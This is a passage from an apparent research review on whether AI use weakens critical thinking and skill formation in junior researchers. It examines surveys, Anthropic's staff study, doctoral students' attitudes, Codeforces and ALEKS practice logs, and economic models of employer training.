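Even if the correlation of −0.49 between AI use and critical thinking is real, weak critical thinking could be the cause of heavy AI use, because people who dislike weighing evidence have more reason to hand that work to AI. Age and education could also produce part of the correlation, since Gerlich's younger and less educated participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower. Education's correlations with AI use and critical thinking are −0.34 and 0.34, and multiplying them gives an expected contribution of about −0.12. Age is missing from the published regression. To produce the whole −0.49 alone, it would need correlations of about 0.7 in size with both variables, which is high, so age and education probably explain only part of the result.

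Differences between people are a less likely explanation for Lee's result, because each participant described several tasks and the statistical model controlled for their tendency to reflect. Differences between tasks are a bigger problem. People trust AI most with easy work, which needs little critical thought whoever does it. In the survey, 55 people said they hadn't thought critically because a task was trivial. The model controlled for the type of task but not its difficulty or importance.

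Differences in task importance alone could produce a large gap in checking. Suppose that people check 30% of trivial tasks and 80% of important ones, however much they trust the AI. If 80% of the tasks they trust it with are trivial, they will check 40% of those tasks (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80%). If only 20% of the other tasks are trivial, they will check 70% of them. With Lee's coefficient, a gap that large would correspond to a difference of almost two points in confidence, although confidence has no effect on checking in this example.

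People may also misjudge their own thinking. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment that varied when participants could use a language model and whether they had enough time. Both affected how well participants did on a critical-thinking task, but their self-ratings hardly changed. Similarly, the Turkish pupils with plain GPT-4 did not notice that they had done worse in their exam.

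Self-reports do have some value. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a questionnaire about how critically people use AI, and those who scored higher also made more accurate judgments in a fact-checking task. But a questionnaire can rank respondents fairly well at one moment and still miss the gradual change in each of them that people worry AI may cause.

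One experiment could separate all these explanations. Researchers would test new doctoral students without AI, then run the trial suggested earlier for six months, with a random half using AI freely and the others using it only for explanations. Random assignment would make the groups alike at the start, and giving both the same tasks would remove differences in difficulty. Researchers would plant faults in some of the AI's output to see who checks it properly. At the end, they would give the students a new test without AI to measure skill directly, and collect self-ratings to see how far the students misjudge themselves.

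The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a study needs about 175 students per group, or about 90 if scores on the first and last tests correlate at 0.7. Few departments take on that many students in a year, so several universities would have to cooperate. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes an easier method for employers, which is to set workers occasional tasks without AI and track how their performance changes. Without random assignment, though, it would be hard to tell whether AI use had caused a decline.

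### Repeated surveys and tests in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether AI use goes with stronger or weaker critical thinking. In *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, Yan, Fang and Zou (2026) call the evidence sharply divided. Their survey of 421 Chinese undergraduates again relies on self-ratings collected at a single time. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) contrasts Gerlich's result with work by Suriano and colleagues, who found that structured conversations with ChatGPT can promote students' critical thinking.

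Following the same people over time would help, but *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that such studies mostly track whether people trust and rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants in three waves. The share who considered AI normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%, and by the third wave 74% consulted it on difficult problems. In that wave, about 64% were confident they could solve complex problems alone, and 59% were confident they could verify an AI's answers to them. The paper interprets its results as an erosion of skill, but these figures measure confidence. People who have learned how often AI is wrong may feel less sure of their checking even if they have become better at it.

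*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, a three-wave study of 372 medical students, found that critical thinking was very stable. Students' scores in the first wave predicted their scores in the second with a standardised coefficient of 0.71, and the second wave predicted the third with a coefficient of 0.74. If critical thinking is as stable in other groups, differences between light and heavy AI users in a single survey could easily date from before they used AI.

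Interviews can pick up changes that questionnaires miss. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) followed professionals, including physicists, as their workplace introduced AI. About six months in, they said they had become less skilled at manual planning and quality checks, and recalled near-misses they had not previously connected with this loss of skill. One physicist said they always checked the AI but sometimes doubted themselves when they disagreed with it. These accounts are useful for deciding what to test, but they concern deskilling rather than skill formation and can't show how much skill anyone lost.

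A few studies pair a survey with a test. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) criticise survey research for relying on how people perceive their own behaviour. They interviewed 22 people, mostly students, and gave them seven short reasoning problems. Those who said AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (r = −0.36). With 22 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.07, so the true correlation could be zero. Participants also had to judge AI's effect on their own patience, and someone who has always been impatient might blame AI.

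*Enhancing or Hindering?* compares Chinese students' AI use with their scores on a creativity test, in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. It measured both at one point in time, so it can't show which came first.

A large sample does not guarantee a reliable survey. In April 2026, a journal of the American Psychological Association published Sarah Baldeo's study of 1,923 adults doing work-like tasks with AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (June 2026), the journal opened an investigation after other researchers called some of the results mathematically impossible. They also objected that the study's title refers to cognitive harm when the study measured confidence and reliance on AI. Baldeo attributes a mismatch in one chart to a rendering error and says the article makes no claim of cognitive decline.

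### What carries over to junior researchers

These surveys include few junior ML researchers. About 18% of Lee's participants worked in computing or mathematics, but the survey did not count researchers separately. Gerlich's sample included 185 students and 323 people with doctorates, but Gerlich did not report their fields. The closest match is *The Impact of Generative AI Use on Graduate Students' Research Competence*, a 2026 survey of graduate students in general, which treats critical thinking as a link between AI use and research competence. It cites earlier studies in which moderate users of AI thought more critically than light or heavy users. If that pattern is real, surveys of mostly light users would find the opposite correlation from surveys of mostly heavy users, which might explain some of the disagreement between surveys.

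Lee's results suggest that juniors with little confidence in themselves and more in the AI might check its work least. A senior researcher might rate their confidence at 4 for doing a task, 4 for evaluating the output and 3 for the AI's ability, while a newcomer might answer 2, 2 and 4. By Lee's coefficients, the newcomer's odds of thinking critically would be about 0.16 times the senior researcher's. If the senior researcher thought critically on 75% of tasks, the newcomer would do so on about 32%. This is a guess to be tested, since it applies correlations from office workers to research and assumes that the two people are otherwise alike. Newcomers may also check more than their confidence suggests, because they expect a supervisor to question the result.

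Besides confidence, a lack of knowledge can get in the way of critical thinking. In Lee's survey, 58 people said they had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject. Similarly, a junior researcher who has never come across a data leak can read an agent's code line by line, honestly report having thought critically about it, and still miss one.

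## What researchers and engineers say about their own skills

Few of the people in those surveys do AI research, but many of Anthropic's staff do. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts, and published the results in December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Some staff said they were learning faster, and many had taken on work outside their field. Others worried that they were losing deeper skills, including those they need to check Claude's work.

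Anthropic was studying its own employees and its own product. About half of the respondents answered an open call in internal chat channels. The rest came from 207 people contacted directly, of whom 31% replied. Respondents gave their names, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led some to overstate Claude's benefits. The complaints are probably more credible than the praise, because few people want to tell their employer that their skills are declining.

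The 2025 answers describe work with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which are much weaker than current models. Anthropic does not seem to have published a newer round of the staff study. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes early results from a survey launched in April 2026 on how people think AI is changing their work, but the company does not present it as a staff study.

### Learning faster and losing depth

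On average, staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Both figures are rough because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands 20 percentage points wide. Among respondents, 55% used Claude every day for debugging, the kind of work the control group in the Trio experiment seems to have learned most from.

One engineer said that testing ideas more quickly had helped them learn faster in some areas. Another said that a cycle of building, meeting and revising had shrunk from a couple of weeks to a couple of hours, with colleagues giving feedback on the spot. Optimists about AI and learning expect this kind of faster feedback.

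The reports about working outside one's field are harder to interpret. A back-end engineer, who normally works on the parts of a system that users don't see, built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. The engineer told them that Claude had done it and said, "I just prompted it." The engineer could do more with Claude's help, but didn't claim to have learned interface design. Others said they could now work "very capably" on unfamiliar parts of a system, but it's unclear whether they meant with Claude or without it.

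Several people described what they no longer pick up along the way. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and builds a mental model of the system in the process. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer reads much less. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now has to ask an AI. *Agents That Teach* (2026), a paper on software development, calls this kind of learning along the way "incidental learning", and uses "knowledge debt" for the gap that builds up when an agent changes code in ways the developer does not fully understand. The paper cites the Trio experiment in support, so it isn't independent evidence of the loss.

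Some staff weren't worried. One had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. Another admitted getting worse at software engineering but said the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". That may be true of someone who once had the skills, but it doesn't apply to a junior who never learned to debug.

It is unclear how common these views were. The comments on skill come mainly from the interviews, and Anthropic does not report how many of the 53 interviewees shared each view. The questionnaire does not cover losing skills, and its closest question is about how often people use Claude to learn things such as new programming languages.

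### The skills needed to supervise Claude

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well means checking its output, and checking code takes the skills that people develop by writing and debugging it. The more of that work they give to Claude, the less they practise those skills. One employee worried more about supervising AI than about their own abilities, because weaker skills would make it harder to use AI safely on important work. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators in 1983, but here the people who do the supervising are making it.

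Most respondents still supervised the AI's work, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their own work. They tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, dull or unimportant, and one person sent "throwaway" debugging or research code straight to Claude. That may be sensible for an expert, but much of what a junior ML researcher writes is research code, and a data leak in it can invalidate a result even if nobody runs the code again.

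Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. Staff told interviewers they kept high-level design for themselves, yet the share of transcripts involving design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. They may have discussed plans with Claude without handing over the decisions. The transcripts don't show whether anyone's skills changed.

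Some engineers thought the paradox would matter less as programming moved to a higher level of abstraction, just as most programmers no longer need to manage a computer's memory by hand. But they can leave that to software because it very rarely makes mistakes, whereas Claude's output still needed checking in 2025. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that people who steer research agents will need to understand more of their field, and more deeply, than before, because the agents will work across all of it. It also suggests that agents far ahead of people could be the best teachers a field has had, though it calls the early evidence on AI teaching mixed.

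A few engineers sometimes solve a problem by hand, even when they know Claude could do it, to keep their skills sharp. Bainbridge proposed something similar for plant operators, but these engineers choose when to practise and could easily skip it under a deadline.

### What the study shows about juniors

Anthropic identifies some of the people it quotes as senior engineers but none as junior. Its published evidence about juniors therefore comes from senior staff and from people whose rank it doesn't give.

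One senior engineer said that AI tools make juniors more productive and bolder in choosing projects. Another was sad that juniors brought them fewer questions, but thought the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster. A third, who had learned software engineering "the hard way", used AI mostly where they already knew what the answer should look like. This engineer said that earlier in their career, they would have needed deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced. The second and third comments can both be true, because a junior can learn facts quickly from Claude's answers and still get too little practice at judging them.

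Asking colleagues less may also affect how well seniors know their juniors. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude, although about half of interviewees said collaboration in their team had not changed. When a junior asks a senior colleague why a loss curve looks odd, the colleague finds out what the junior doesn't understand. If the junior asks Claude instead, the colleague may see only the finished work.

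Anthropic's questionnaire asked respondents for their years of experience in software engineering, with "less than 3 years" as the lowest option, how many people they managed, and whether they did mostly research or mostly engineering. Anthropic could have used these answers to compare juniors with seniors, but it published no breakdown by any of them, so the published results don't show whether junior researchers use Claude differently from senior engineers.

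### Researchers in software engineering

A survey of academics found a similar worry about training, although none of its questions mentioned it. For *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) invited people who had published in leading software-engineering conferences and journals since 2023, and received 457 responses between June and September 2025. About 74% of respondents used generative AI for research, ranging from 66% of those in advanced careers to 86% of early-career researchers.

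At the end, 63 people answered an open invitation to add final thoughts. Nine of them raised the training of new researchers, five writing about education and four about loss of skill. Those nine are one in seven of the commenters and 2% of the whole sample. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people share the concern, since those who wrote about something else, or wrote nothing, may have agreed.

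One of the nine explained how students might lose their place in research even if AI did no harm to learning. Researchers with AI can do much more of a project alone, and it takes them longer to teach a student to do the work and inspect the output than to do it themselves, so they will ask students for less help. Elsewhere in the survey, the same person welcomed the chance to focus on the problem instead of its implementation. But students often do the implementation, so this change could take away their work.

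Other respondents argued that AI weakens learning. One had spent about five years learning to carry out systematic literature reviews, which collect and assess the published studies on a question by a fixed procedure. After seeing on a course how easily AI can do this, the respondent wrote that AI "steals the opportunity" to learn. Another said that researchers no longer have to work closely with the data, because a model can summarise it. A third thought AI useful to skilled researchers but dangerous for novices, who can't tell right information from wrong.

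Some respondents were optimistic. One was glad to be able to use a programming language or method without first becoming an expert in it, and another thought AI would open the field to people without systematic knowledge of it. These benefits are real, but they concern what people can do with AI's help, so the optimists and the person who learned literature reviews the slow way could both be right.

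Trinkenreich and colleagues recommend that supervisors and graduate programmes plan opportunities for students to analyse data, write and think critically without AI. They do not give the career stage of the people they quote, so readers cannot tell which of these worries came from students and which from professors.

### Which tasks doctoral students would give to AI

A much larger survey does identify its respondents as students. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed answers that the journal *Nature* collected in May and June 2025 from 3,785 PhD students in science, engineering, mathematics and medicine. The students rated how comfortable they were with using AI for five research tasks. The table gives shares calculated from the published counts, and the remaining students were neutral or didn't know.

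| Task | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% |
| Tracking new literature | 43% | 35% |
| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% |

Angelini and Lyrvall then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group (44%) accepted AI for literature but was less comfortable with it for other tasks, a pattern the researchers call a "division of labour". Another 34% were uncomfortable with AI for nearly everything, 16% were comfortable with it throughout, and 7% mostly answered "don't know".

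The "division of labour" is less sharp than the name suggests. In that group, 36% were comfortable with AI designing experiments and 33% were uncomfortable, even though this is one of the tasks its members supposedly keep for themselves. The division is somewhat clearer for writing (33% comfortable, 42% uncomfortable) and for data collection and analysis (33% and 40%).

The survey items don't show why students draw the line there. Angelini and Lyrvall suggest that writing, analysis and design feel closer to a researcher's own contribution and responsibility. They add that students may be uncomfortable because they don't know the tools well or doubt their reliability, and that the results can't show whether students want to protect their own learning. A student who thinks AI analyses data badly might hand the work over once a better model appears, but one who wants to learn data analysis would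 still have a reason to do it themselves.

If students do keep some tasks for the sake of learning, summarising literature is a questionable one to hand to AI. Newcomers find out from papers which methods researchers in a field trust and which results have failed to hold up. A summary may leave out an unusual choice of dataset that would have made a careful reader suspicious. But summaries probably do little harm when a student is using them to decide which of 200 papers to read properly.

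Students in their first two years did not clearly differ in attitude from those further on. The respondents volunteered, so the shares may not hold for PhD students in general. A bigger limitation for ML is that none of the five tasks is writing code.

### Graduate students on Reddit

Coding was the most common use of AI in a July 2026 study of posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people write under pseudonyms. In *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills*, de Freitas, Alves and colleagues (2026) searched five Reddit forums on research and computing. They found 1,383 posts and kept 54, along with their comments. Of those 54 posts, 16 came from a machine-learning forum.

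Commenters mostly objected to accepting AI output without checking it, not to using AI. Some thought it reasonable to delegate a task if the student could do it without help and checked the result. One described writing the critical parts of an ML project by hand, including the loss and the evaluation, then asking agents to tidy and extend the code. That would protect against some errors, but in the cancer example the leak came from choosing the genes before the evaluation began, and someone working this way might well have left that step to the agent.

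Several people warned against giving AI the difficult parts of a task. One wrote that "you can't outsource the struggle and still get the skill", and had seen junior engineers produce decent code by prompting but fail when they had to debug something new. Another argued, as Anthropic's staff did, that people who let AI replace skills they should be developing become less able to check its output. But someone else said that students can now learn ten times as fast as earlier PhDs, and another said that people who can't use AI to work faster will soon be "out of the game".

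Supervisors may add to the pressure to delegate. One student insisted on doing most literature reviews and implementations themselves to absorb the material, while their advisers recommended language models for quicker results. A few students with dyslexia, attention disorders or other disabilities said that AI gave them access to research work, which is a reason not to treat all reliance on it as avoidance.

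The sample is too limited to show what graduate students in general think or do. De Freitas and colleagues could not verify who the commenters were, and the discussions include advisers, instructors and people in industry as well as students. People who are annoyed or worried are also more likely to post. Of the 122 excerpts about programming skills, 80 came from four threads, and six of the 54 posts date from before 2022, when chat assistants were not yet in common use. The review helps identify which arguments people make, but the number of excerpts is weak evidence of how many people agree with them.

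No one seems to have surveyed ML doctoral students or AI alignment trainees about how AI affects their skills. The closest is a 2025 survey of 123 alumni of MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with research mentors in each cohort. According to an unofficial analysis, the survey covers their jobs, funding and publications, and what they credit the programme with. Adding a few questions about AI would be easy, but giving each new cohort a short test without AI would be more informative.

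### Comparing the reports with tests

In the Trio experiment and the web-game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, people with more AI help understood less afterwards. These results support the Anthropic engineers' reports of lost incidental learning. Both experiments lasted only an hour or two, which is too short to support the engineers' fear that skills decline over months.

Reports of faster learning have less support. The gain among the Middlebury students is consistent with reports from people who use AI to explain concepts, but the Trio experiment, which found a loss, is closer to an engineer's work. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning*, a 2026 experience report, 80% of the students who answered said an AI reviewer had helped improve their coding skills, but only 16 students took the survey. The Turkish pupils also credited their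 AI tutor with gains that their exams didn't show.

The stories about working outside one's field most resemble the trial at Boston Consulting Group, where help from ChatGPT gave consultants no measurable advantage in knowledge. The back-end engineer who built an interface might have done no better on a test of interface design, though someone who built ten and asked questions along the way might learn a lot.

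None of these experiments tested the paradox of supervision directly. The six-month trial of doctoral students suggested earlier would, because it includes planted faults in the AI's output. People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. Anthropic cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped up their work. Speed is probably easier to judge than learning, because it can be timed.

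Juniors may find it especially hard to notice what they aren't learning. Unlike the Anthropic employee who used to explore every setting of a new tool, someone who has always had an agent has no earlier way of working to compare with. They may sincerely report learning quickly while missing skills that an older colleague would expect.

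## Records of practice from programming contests and course platforms

People who have always worked with AI offer no comparison with their work before it, but websites that log every attempt at a problem can supply part of that comparison. Two studies from 2026 use such logs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows the same competitive programmers for up to eight years, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares maths students before and after ChatGPT's release. Both also include results from tests that bar AI. Fan finds no other large dataset on AI use that also measures unassisted skill, but still ranks both studies as observational evidence. Neither study assigned AI use at random, and neither could identify who used it.

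### Competitive programmers on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website where people write short programs to solve algorithm problems. The site runs each program on test cases and reports whether it passed. It holds contests several times a week and gives every contestant a rating like a chess player's, which rises when they finish above people with similar ratings. Practice does not affect the rating, and people are allowed to use AI when they practice.

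In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao follows 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 appear on the rosters of two elite contests. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for teams of three from one university, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school pupils chosen through national olympiads. In the finals of both contests, contestants work under supervision without their own devices or outside help. The published rules don't mention AI, but these conditions keep it out, so the scores measure unassisted skill.

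Codeforces does not record which tools people use, so Yao infers AI reliance from how they practise. A person working alone often submits a program, fails, finds the bug and tries again within minutes. An AI-written solution may pass first time, and if it fails, the user may struggle to repair code they didn't write. Yao combines three measures into one score, with roughly equal weights:

- the share of problems solved on the first attempt
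- the median number of attempts per solved problem
- how often a new attempt follows a failed one within 30 minutes

More first-time successes, fewer attempts and fewer quick retries give a higher score.

The share of problems a user solves on the first attempt is not just a measure of skill. Before ChatGPT, higher-rated users solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt (r = −0.09), presumably because they chose harder ones. When a user's own rating rose by 100 points, their first-attempt share rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

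It is less clear that the score measures AI use. People who joined after June 2021, when GitHub released an early version of its coding assistant Copilot, shifted towards this style more than people who had joined by 2018. But established users did not move towards it when ChatGPT came out. The newest and oldest users also did not differ on the easiest problems, and they differed most on those rated 2,000 to 2,399. In September 2024, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o1 model had a rating of 1,807 in simulated contests. By the usual rating formula, a contestant at that level has about a one in ten chance of solving a problem rated 2,200. Until then, AI probably produced few first-time successes on such problems, unless it had memorised published solutions. A person who read a published solution before submitting would have the same record without using AI.

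### Ratings and contest scores

Yao measures growth by subtracting a user's average rating before ChatGPT's release from their average in the three years after it, and adjusts for the earlier rating. This analysis covers the 6,690 users who kept practising.

| Group | Users | Difference in rating gain per unit of the practice score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on an ICPC or IOI roster | 5,283 | −12.2 | −17.0 to −7.4 |
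| On a roster | 1,407 | −2.4 | −10.9 to 6.1 |
| Gap between the groups | | −9.8 | −19.6 to −0.1 |

Among users not on a roster, a practice score one standard deviation (about 1.5 units) higher went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. The average gain across all users was 300. The association is real but small, since an 18-point deficit lowers a contestant's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 47%. It was stronger among people who joined after Copilot's release, at −23.1 points per unit for those not on a roster. For the 260 roster members who joined in that period, the estimate was +13.7 points per unit, with a standard error of 17.4.

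The ICPC results point in the opposite direction. For each contestant, Yao measured how far their practice style had shifted since the year before ChatGPT. Among the 67 contestants who had joined Codeforces after Copilot's release, each one-standard-deviation increase in this shift was associated with their team solving about 0.12 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8. This association could be due to chance (p = 0.055). It differs from the association for the oldest users (p = 0.028), but a more cautious calculation of the uncertainty raises the p-value for that difference to 0.18. The IOI results are in the same direction but are too imprecise to add much evidence.

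### Yao's explanation

Yao argues that some people practise hard and use AI to get more out of their practice, while others have AI do the practice for them. A contest that bars AI keeps out the second group, so a high practice score is a bad sign among ordinary users but not among those who qualified.

A small model makes the argument precise. Skill is z = L(e, a), where e is effort in practice and a is AI use. Without effort there is no skill, however much AI a person uses, so L(0, a) = 0. With effort, more AI makes the practice more productive. Effort has a cost κ, and qualifying brings a reward V to anyone whose skill reaches the threshold z̄. A learner makes the effort if

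V × Pr(z ≥ z̄) > κ.

If qualifying is worth ten times the effort of practising properly, for example, the effort is worthwhile only for people who would have more than a 10% chance of qualifying if they made it. So an AI-free test might do little for learners who expect to fail even if they practise properly. Yao's data can't show whether the contests change how people practise or only select people who already practised well.

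The model assumes that AI makes hard practice more productive, so it can't be evidence for that claim. The evidence has to come from the contrast between the two settings, where, according to Yao's abstract, "the same practice input" has opposite signs. But the rating analysis uses the level of the practice score after ChatGPT, while the ICPC analysis uses the change in it. When Yao repeats the rating analysis with the change, the loss among users not on a roster disappears (+2.6 points per unit, p = 0.38). Yao replies that the model makes no prediction for this case, because a shift towards the AI style in a mixed group could mean either kind of use. That is consistent, but it leaves the contrast much weaker than the abstract suggests.

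### Talent, motivation and errors in detection

Roster members were already stronger programmers, and practice style may matter less for strong programmers. Among people not on a roster who had reached a rating of 1,800, the association was small and could be due to chance (−2.9 points per unit). They had not reached the finals, but in this respect they resembled people who had. When Yao compared the groups within the same range of earlier ratings, the gap shrank overall (−7.1, p = 0.14) but grew to −50.6 among the 547 people in that range who had joined after Copilot's release (p = 0.005). This last result favours Yao's explanation over talent, though it comes from a small subgroup and is one of many comparisons.

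Motivation is harder to rule out. People who are losing interest may choose easy problems, solve them on the first try and improve little, without using AI. Adjusting for the amount of practice leaves the gap at −9.8, but this doesn't account for how hard the problems were. Roster members also tend to have coaches and teammates, who may keep them working on hard problems regardless of their own habits. Yao acknowledges that the data can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of selection.

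Dropout adds to the doubt, because the requirement to keep practising excluded 43% of roster members and 34% of the others. With a looser requirement, the association among roster members becomes clearly negative (−7.5, p = 0.040). In Yao's worst-case calculation, the gap between the groups is almost zero.

Random errors in detecting AI use would usually hide an association, but errors related to progress, such as counting people who read published solutions as AI users, could create one. The overall result also depends on how Yao builds the score. Without the measure of quick retries, the gap between the groups shrinks to −3.9 (p = 0.45), although the gap among people who joined after Copilot's release grows.

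Codeforces ratings don't reliably measure unassisted skill either. Codeforces restricted AI in rated contests only in September 2024, and Um_nik, who has coordinated contests there, writes that nobody can completely prevent cheating with language models online. AtCoder extended a similar ban to another series of online contests in October 2025 (*Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*). Cheating with AI would raise some heavy users' ratings, which would hide part of any loss in skill. The ICPC results avoid this problem, but they cover too few recent entrants to show whether AI-assisted practice helped them.

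### Maths students before and after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3.2 million attempts at problems on ALEKS, a website for learning maths. Students from about age ten to college made these attempts between 2015 and 2025. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

The study compares two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving points on the screen, were much harder to pass to a chatbot. If students became weaker or the website became faster, the time spent on both kinds should change, whereas chatbot use should reduce it mainly for word problems. The statistical model gives each topic and each quarter of the year its own baseline, then estimates how much further the time on word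 problems fell with each quarter after ChatGPT's release.

Over 11 quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems (a drop of 0.0284 in log time per quarter). The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among the youngest pupils. Older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems before ChatGPT, so adjusting for that trend makes the falls larger.

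Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students were studying less because they had become more efficient. They looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign students to maths courses. The time students took over word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by about 12% without supervision but didn't change under supervision. If students had become faster at solving word problems themselves, they should have been faster under supervision too.

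The placement test also shows whether students answered correctly. Students usually take it first without supervision, practise on the website, and then take it again. To measure what students had retained, the researchers used the one question in 30 that the software assigns at random rather than by the student's level. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell 25% with supervision and rose 85% without it. If 60% of word-problem answers had been correct before, and performance on graph problems stayed the same, about 53% would be correct afterward with supervision and 74% without it. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would conclude that students were improving.

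The supervised loss is equivalent to about 0.16 standard deviations, close to the 0.2 for plain GPT-4 in the Turkish school. This is an average over everyone tested, so if AI use caused the loss, it could be larger among heavy users. But the estimate is based on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues also ran a shuffle test like the one in the cancer example, randomly relabelling which questions were word problems. The p-value was 0.056 when they shuffled across all questions and 0.027 when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

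The researchers argue that no explanation other than AI predicts a fall in supervised tests and a rise in unsupervised ones. That is true of any single explanation, but two causes together could produce the same pattern. Students may have used AI during unsupervised tests, while disrupted schooling in the pandemic left them worse at reading word problems. The researchers repeated the analysis without data from the pandemic quarters, but the students tested in later years had still been through that schooling. The figures on study time and retention also come from different groups of students, so the records can't show whether the people who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed.

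It would be hard to extend the comparison into 2026, because AI systems that control a browser may now be able to solve the graph problems too.

### What carries over to machine-learning research

Competitive programming resembles the coding part of ML research because both require people to turn an idea into exact code and work out why it fails. AI is strong at both tasks. ICPC contestants are also university students who practise for years, often with no one checking how they practise, so they resemble doctoral students more closely than participants in an hour-long paid experiment do. The maths students are less similar because they were working through set exercises in elementary topics.

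Contest problems are much more closed than research questions, though. The organisers know each problem has a solution, and the contestant only has to find it. An ML researcher has to decide which question is worth asking and whether an experiment can answer it, and may spend months on an idea that doesn't work. Neither study measured skill at choosing questions.

Feedback is also much slower and noisier in research. Codeforces usually gives a verdict within minutes, and resubmitting a correct program gives the same result. An ML experiment may take days, and its score varies with the model's random starting point. Suppose a new method improves accuracy by half a percentage point, and repeated runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of half a point. If a student runs each method once, the worse method will score higher about 24% of the time. To bring that below 5%, the student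 needs six runs of each.

This noise makes some of the contest evidence hard to apply to ML research. In programming practice, each failed attempt shows that the code is wrong, so contestants who stop retrying lose a reliable way to learn. An ML student who reruns an experiment until the score improves may only be selecting a lucky run, while one who thinks for two days and runs it once may learn more. On Yao's practice score, the second student would rank as more reliant on AI.

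First-time success is also weaker evidence of good work in ML research than on Codeforces. A program that Codeforces accepts on the first try nearly always works, whoever wrote it, whereas a good score on the first run of an experiment may only be the result of data leakage, as in the cancer example. A student who delegates experiments to AI can therefore keep getting good scores from bad experiments. This habit could do more harm in ML research than in contest practice, where the next supervised contest would expose it.

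## Whether employers will still train juniors: economic models and hiring data

Unlike a competitive programmer, who can practise at home for almost nothing, a junior researcher needs a university or an employer to provide a project, a supervisor and computing time. Employers have done so partly because juniors do useful work while they learn. Economists have begun to model what happens when AI does that work more cheaply, and others are checking whether firms already hire fewer young people. The models describe employers such as law firms and banks, and the hiring data cover whole economies, so both apply to ML research only by analogy.

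### Routine work as payment for training

Firms have always had a reason to train too few people. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* traces the argument to the economist Gary Becker. If a firm teaches skills that are useful to any employer in the field, a rival can hire the worker away once the training ends. Firms avoid this loss by having juniors bring in revenue while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave.

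This example, with invented numbers, shows how AI could upset this arrangement. Suppose that training a junior researcher costs a lab 100 in wages and senior staff's time, and that the junior's routine work during training is worth 60, for a net cost of 40. A trained researcher is worth 150 more to an employer than their pay, but half of them leave for a rival before the lab gains any of that. The lab therefore expects to gain 75 from each junior it trains, which leaves it 35 better off after the net cost.

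If AI does the routine work for almost nothing, the trainee's share of that work no longer brings in 60. The lab would spend 100 to get back 75, so it stops training. Training is still worthwhile for the labs as a group, because whichever lab ends up employing the trainee gets the full 150. If every lab trained, each would lose half its trainees but hire as many from its rivals, and would come out 50 ahead per trainee. But each lab would gain even more by training nobody and hiring the others' trainees.

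AI could also make training profitable again. If it made a trained researcher worth 220 instead of 150, the lab could expect to get back 110.

Juniors could pay to close the gap themselves, since they will earn more once trained, but most don't have the money, and a promise to pay later is hard to enforce. Two of the main models of AI and apprenticeship start from this problem.

### Garicano and Rayo: the gap between AI and a trained expert

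*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the bargain between one expert and one novice. The novice has no money and can't commit to staying after the training ends. An expert who taught everything at once would lose the novice, so the expert teaches gradually, and the novice works for less than the value of what they produce during the training.

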